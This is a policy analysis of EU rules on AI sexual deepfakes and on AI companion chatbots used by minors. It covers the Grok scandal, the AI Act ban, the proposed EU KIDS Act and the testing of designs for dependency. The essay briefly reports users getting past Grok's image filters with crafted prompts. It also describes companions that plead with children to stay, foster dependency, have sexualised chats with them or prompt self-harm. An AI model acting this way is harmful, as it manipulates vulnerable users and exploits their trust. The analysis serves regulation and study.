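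Other laws help after the content has been made. The DSA requires platforms to act on illegal content once they know about it, and a 2024 directive on violence against women covers the sharing of intimate images without consent. But before 2026, no EU law specifically banned the apps that make such images.

### From the Parliament's resolution to the ban

On 26 November 2025 the Parliament adopted a resolution on protecting minors online, which is a political statement and does not change the law. The European Parliament (2025) warns that chatbots, AI companions and synthetic content put minors at greater risk than adults, "as their cognitive abilities are still developing". Negreiro's July summary has almost the same words. The drafters may have used the briefing, but the argument is too common for the similarity to prove it. At committee stage, members had also called for a minimum age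 of 16 for social media across the EU, according to SCL's *European Parliament committee calls for new EU measures to make online services* (2025).

The Grok scandal had more effect. In early January 2026 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, was making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, dozens of them involving children, according to Heinz and Batista Cabanas. At that rate it would have made 8 million in fifty days, so the worldwide forecast for 2025 could as easily be too low as too high. The Commission opened an investigation. X then limited the feature to paying subscribers and blocked images of real people in revealing clothing in some countries, but users still found prompts that got past the restrictions.

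Politicians disagreed about what had gone wrong. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Digital Omnibus on AI, saw a gap in the law. *Letting AI strip women is a new form of gender-based violence*, from the centre-right EPP Group, blames weak enforcement of existing rules. Both were partly right, because the DSA already let the Commission investigate X but regulates what platforms do and does not ban an image generator as such.

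The Parliament and the Council agreed on the ban on 7 May 2026 as part of the Omnibus, and it has applied since 2 December. Heinz and Batista Cabanas describe how the deal works:

- Nobody may offer AI systems designed to make sexual images, video or audio of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
- Developers of general-purpose systems must anticipate misuse and build in safeguards, including against prompts written to get round the filters.
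- The ban also covers organisations and people who use AI to make such content.
- Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities can take products off the market.

This addresses the problem much better than labelling because it applies before the image exists. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member, said lawmakers had targeted the technology because "we cannot enforce human behaviour here".

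That choice also limits the ban. A company with customers in the EU can be fined, but no company filters the prompts when someone runs a freely downloaded model on a home computer. Unless the Omnibus also changed the definition of a deployer, the rule on use does not cover people acting purely privately, despite what press reports suggest about individual users. National criminal law and schools still matter more than the AI Act when a teenager makes a deepfake from a classmate's picture.

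### The missing indicators

Negreiro ends both papers by pointing out that the EU has no common indicators, in February on children's use of generative AI and in July on their use of the internet generally. The EU tracks its 2030 digital targets through the Digital Decade programme, and Negreiro suggested using the programme's next review, planned for June 2026, to add some on children and AI.

The lack of data explains some of the problems with the figures. Negreiro had to use a British survey to describe children in the EU, even though the UK had left it five years earlier.

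More data is now available. Chounta reports that 63.8% of 16- to 24-year-olds across the EU used generative AI in 2025, and concludes that AI use is the norm in European schools. This doesn't follow from the figure, because many people in this age group have left school and everyone under 16 is excluded. According to Trindade Pereira (2026), EU co-funded hotlines received more than 4.5 million reports of potentially illegal content in 2025, over half of them related to child sexual abuse. Those numbers depend on how many people report what they see.

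The best source on children themselves is an academic report, *European children's use and understanding of generative AI* (2026). It draws on a survey by the research network EU Kids Online of 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries, and on interviews with 244 teenagers. The LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026) calls this the first large-scale comparative evidence of its kind in Europe. The survey includes non-EU countries such as Norway and Serbia and leaves out several member states, so it can't replace an official EU indicator. But it shows that researchers can put comparable questions to children as young as nine in many countries. An EU indicator would require asking such questions in all 27 member states, often enough to show a trend.

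## The 2026 briefing on AI companions

Negreiro's most recent briefing, written with Öykü Dilara Anaç and published in May 2026, covers chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Its main legal point is that the EU has no law specific to these AI companions, although existing laws may apply. That is still correct in December 2026, but the existing laws leave large gaps, and in September the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act to fill some of them. Press coverage of the briefing has also spread an implausible claim that a fifth of European adults have a romantic relationship with a chatbot.

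### What counts as a companion

Negreiro and Anaç use the term "AI companions" only for chatbots designed for emotional engagement, such as Character.AI and Replika, where users customise a companion and can become strongly attached to it. The idea of a talking machine is much older. Colombo goes back to Eliza, a chatbot from the 1960s, in *AI companions, the spread of chatbots with which we create emotional relationships*, an article on the briefing in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Language models, together with voices and avatars, can now make talking to a chatbot feel like a relationship.

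The definition depends on the designer's intent, but people also turn to general chatbots for company. "Even ordinary chatbots can become companions," says Yoshua Bengio, lead author of the International AI Safety Report, in Spotmedia's *AI chatbots are not our friends*. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2026), which advises the US state's lawmakers, concluded that the distinction between companions and general chatbots is not meaningful for policy.

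According to Colombo, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in September 2025, while Character.AI has a little over 20 million a month. If only 3% of ChatGPT's users treated it as a companion, they would match Character.AI's entire user base. Negreiro and Anaç say that general-purpose and companion chatbots share some problems, but a law that used their definition of AI companions could miss much of the behaviour they worry about.

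### How many people use them

Most of the use figures in Colombo's article are for general chatbots, such as the 159 million people in the EU who used ChatGPT each month as of March 2026. The article has fewer figures on companions. Replika reported a 35% increase in use during the pandemic, but this is the company's own figure and comes without a baseline. Companion use grew quickly between 2024 and 2025, the gap between men and women narrowed, and companions became more popular with people aged 18 to 35.

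Those are adults, but the briefing's summary is mostly about children. The best-known figures for teenagers are American. Davidson's *Top 4 Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2026) cites a 2025 report by the campaign group Common Sense Media, which found that 72% of US teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly, meaning at least a few times a month.

More recently, in June 2026, YouGov surveyed 970 French children aged 11 to 17 for the think tank interface. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, reports that 16% of the 11- and 12-year-olds regularly used AI companions, although most of these services exclude under-13s. The percentage is only a rough guide, because it represents about 45 of 280 children if YouGov surveyed similar numbers at each age.

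### The claim about romantic relationships

According to Colombo, 20% of European adults "claim to have a romantic relationship" with their chatbot (26% of men and 15% of women). Colombo credits this to a report called European Tech Insights 2024. The percentages are consistent, since 26 and 15 average about 20. But a fifth of the EU's roughly 370 million adults would be 74 million people, more than three times Character.AI's worldwide user base. It would also be nearly half the number of people in the EU who used ChatGPT for any purpose in a typical month in early 2026, and the survey is older than that.

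A narrower version of the claim may be true. A poll could easily get 20% if the question was whether people would consider such a relationship, or if the sample only included people who already used companions. The figure also went from a survey report to an Italian newspaper, apparently through the briefing, and was then machine-translated into English. "Would have" could have become "have" at any of those steps. The figure isn't safe to quote without checking the survey's question and sample.

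### Benefits and harms

The benefits in Colombo's account come from research conducted in 2025. Users felt less lonely, had somewhere to talk without being judged, looked for help with mental health problems and practised social skills they could use offline.

The list of harms is longer. A companion tends to confirm what its user already thinks, so prejudices go unchallenged. Users may see less of people their own age, and their language skills and schoolwork may suffer. The main psychological worry is that a lonely person turns to a companion, becomes more isolated and then needs the companion more. Companions have had sexualised conversations with some children or prompted them to harm themselves, and US courts are hearing cases that involve suicides. Colombo points out that it is difficult to prove that a platform caused such harm.

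Users' trust in AI companions creates commercial problems. People tell a companion things they would not type into a search engine, and companies can use their attachment to sell subscriptions. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, Goutbeek worries more about advertising, which OpenAI decided in January 2026 to introduce on ChatGPT. Goutbeek argues that advertising gives chatbot companies the same incentives that made social media worse, and that users and regulators will find the risks much harder to detect.

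The environmental objection is the weakest. Colombo mentions a high environmental impact but gives no figure, and energy use is a problem for all chatbots. The only obvious difference is that people may talk to a companion for longer.

### What studies show about loneliness and dependence

Studies disagree about whether companions make people more or less lonely. Colombo reports research that found they reduced loneliness. Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy* describes a study by OpenAI and MIT of about 1,000 ChatGPT users, which found that heavy use correlated with loneliness and emotional attachment. According to Spotmedia, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 called the evidence mixed but noted that some studies found more loneliness and less social contact among frequent users.

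These results could all be true. A conversation can comfort someone for an evening, while months of such conversations can take the place of time with friends. Loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots more.

The French survey has the same problem. Half of the regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers surveyed, but Galissaire rightly says that unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. YouGov also found that 59% of companion users said they spent more time on companions than they would like, compared with 45% for general chatbots. That is a reason to look at how companions are designed, but it doesn't show that users are dependent on them.

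*AI Chatbots as Companions* (Greene-Sanders, 2026), a paper for the US Congress, notes that much of what is known comes from short-term studies or from the companies, and suggests that Congress could fund longer studies. Evidence on minors is especially thin. The Virginia report found documented emotional harm among both adults and minors, generally in people who had turned to chatbots for romance, intimacy or mental health support. It describes the harm as correlated with chatbot use and does not claim that chatbots caused it.

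Goutbeek's review of the evidence suggests that the disagreement also arises because outcomes depend heavily on design choices. If so, a study of one app is weak evidence about another, and the case for regulating specific features is stronger than the case for keeping teenagers away from companions altogether.

### Existing law and a 14-year-old user

Of the three EU laws that Negreiro and Anaç name, only the GDPR has clearly been used against a companion app. Suppose a 14-year-old girl talks to a standalone companion every night. It remembers that she was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her and asks her to stay when she says goodbye. After a few months, she has stopped seeing her friends.

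The AI Act bans manipulative techniques and, separately, the exploitation of people's vulnerability because of their age. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, stresses in Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety* that the ban on manipulation covers all AI systems, including chatbots that otherwise have only transparency duties. Both bans have the significant-harm condition that BEUC objects to, although recital 29 mentions psychological health and harm that builds up over time. BEUC also complains that it is unclear which practices count as manipulative. The bigger difficulty is that an authority would have to prove that the app's design distorted the girl's behaviour, when she was lonely before she installed it.

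The Act's disclosure duty won't help her much either, because she has always known that she is talking to a machine. The Embassy of Good Science's policy brief *Ethical challenges of AI companions* argues that disclosure is insufficient because people can become attached to a machine even when they know it is one. Labels on sexual deepfakes have the same weakness.

The DSA looks more promising at first. In *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, Galissaire (2026) explains that Article 28 requires online platforms open to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security, but exempts micro and small companies. In February 2026, the Commission also made a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA, as it told the Parliament (European Commission, 2026).

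But the DSA defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, and a private chat with a bot does not do that. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) concludes that the DSA covers AI harms on platforms but not those from standalone chatbots. The girl would probably have more protection if she were talking to My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat. A campaign presentation published by Better Internet for Kids (2026) suggests treating large standalone chatbots as very large search engines under the DSA, and making chatbots a separate category when the EU reviews the law in 2027. Only the second suggestion would help her, because the threshold for a very large search engine is 45 million monthly users in the EU, more than double the figure Colombo gives for Character.AI worldwide.

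The GDPR does apply to her conversations. If the app relies on consent to process her data, she must be 16 to give it herself, though national governments can lower this age to 13. At 14, she needs a parent's consent in Germany but not in Italy. Anything she says about her health or sexuality has extra protection.

In 2025, Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to fine Luka, the American company behind the AI companion Replika, €5 million for failing to establish a legal basis for using people's data, giving an inadequate privacy notice and having had no working age checks. However, a company could fix all of these problems and still sell a companion that begs a teenager not to leave. BEUC adds that the GDPR is hard to apply to language models in practice, because companies train them on large amounts of possibly personal data and disclose little about that data.

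### The EU KIDS Act

Few countries had put forward legislation specifically on AI companions when Negreiro and Anaç wrote. California had passed a law on companion chatbots in autumn 2025, and China's was due to take effect in July 2026. The European Commission followed on 17 September with its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, under which children under 15 would no longer be able to open accounts by themselves on certain social networks and video-sharing platforms.

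The rules for companions are in Article 14. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, and Galissaire describe its main duties:

- Providers must avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- By default, a system may not reuse what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.
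- Providers must assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards, although micro and small companies do not have to do the monitoring.
- Social networks, video platforms and games may not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.
- Parents must be able to enable and control access for children under 13.

The same duties apply to general chatbots that minors can use, so a company can't avoid them by marketing its companion as an assistant.

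Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. That overstates the proposal. Roeingh points out that Article 14 does not ban emotional engagement, so a chatbot could still comfort a sad teenager. An EU official told reporters that chatbot providers would have to use some form of age assurance, such as estimating age from behaviour.

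The age rules for social networks and companions are inconsistent. A child of 12 could not have an account on the social networks concerned but could use a companion if a parent allowed it. At 14 the child would need a parent to set up a restricted social media account, while Galissaire mentions no parental requirement for companions at that age. The Parliament's resolution of November 2025 set a minimum age of 16 for both, or 13 with parental consent, according to the European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. Galissaire accepts there may be good reasons for the difference but wants the Commission to support it with evidence.

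In early December 2026, the KIDS Act is still a proposal. The European Commission invited comments until 26 November in *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act* and will summarise them for the Parliament and the Council. A second bill under consideration, the Digital Fairness Act, deals with unfair commercial practices online.

### Testing for dependency

Article 14 calls for companies to predict, before release, whether a design is likely to make children dependent. Roeingh explains why this is difficult. Each message in the 14-year-old's conversations is harmless by itself, so a reviewer who checks transcripts for forbidden content will find none. The harm comes from months of repetition. The same design may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and returning to a companion for comfort isn't in itself a sign of dependency.

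Roeingh identifies some warning signs, such as a bot that acts upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. Companies could test for these, for example by saying goodbye to a companion a thousand times and counting how often it pleads with the user to stay. But a bot that is always warm and agreeable would pass that test and might still create dependency. This warmth can come from how companies train language models, which Article 14 doesn't expressly address.

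Monitoring after release is therefore the more useful check, and the exemption for small companies is a mistake. The EU doesn't count users when it measures a company's size, so a start-up with 20 employees could have a million teenage users without having to find out how its product affects them.

The memory rule is meant to make a companion feel less like someone who knows the child, but it also creates a risk. If a child mentioned suicidal thoughts last night, a system with no memory of this may miss the danger today. The safety exception is meant for such cases, but to use it a company has to keep and analyse some of the most sensitive things a child has said.

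### The dispute over stricter rules

The best evidence for stricter rules comes from the apps themselves. AI Accountability Lab's *Policy Brief on AI Companions* reports 276 dark patterns in five companion apps. Dark patterns are designs that manipulate users into choices they might not otherwise make. The brief also reports 171 instances of anthropomorphism, where the design makes the software seem human. Such counts depend on how researchers define a pattern and separate similar ones, and five apps can't represent the whole market. Still, the findings show that a regulator can find manipulation by inspecting a product, without proving that it harmed a particular child.

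BEUC wants stronger protection for the same reason, and the children's rights network Eurochild calls the KIDS Act a necessary step. Dozens of members of the Parliament went further in early 2026 and asked the Commission to consider restricting companion services, according to Spotmedia.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, opposes broad limits. Its *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) argues that bans prevent legitimate uses, force companies to adopt problematic age checks and often cover general-purpose chatbots too. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (August 2026) recommends parental controls such as time limits, privacy settings and content filters.

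ITIF was writing about American bills, and its first objection mostly doesn't apply to the KIDS Act, which doesn't ban companions. The objection to age checks is stronger. Adults also have to go through them, and Negreiro's 2023 note found that children easily got round most of them. The complaint about general chatbots is less convincing, because many people use them for emotional support.

Parental controls also depend on parents knowing what their children are doing. In the French survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general chatbots at least weekly, but only 26% of parents thought their children did. 32% of parents felt they had enough support in helping their children with generative AI, and 42% said they had none.

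The two sides are closer on manipulative design. ITIF also criticises features that exploit children's inability to recognise manipulation, such as a chatbot that unlocks rewards after a certain amount of conversation. A ban on specific features would be much easier to enforce than a general duty to avoid dependency, although lawmakers would have to keep updating it as companies found new ones.
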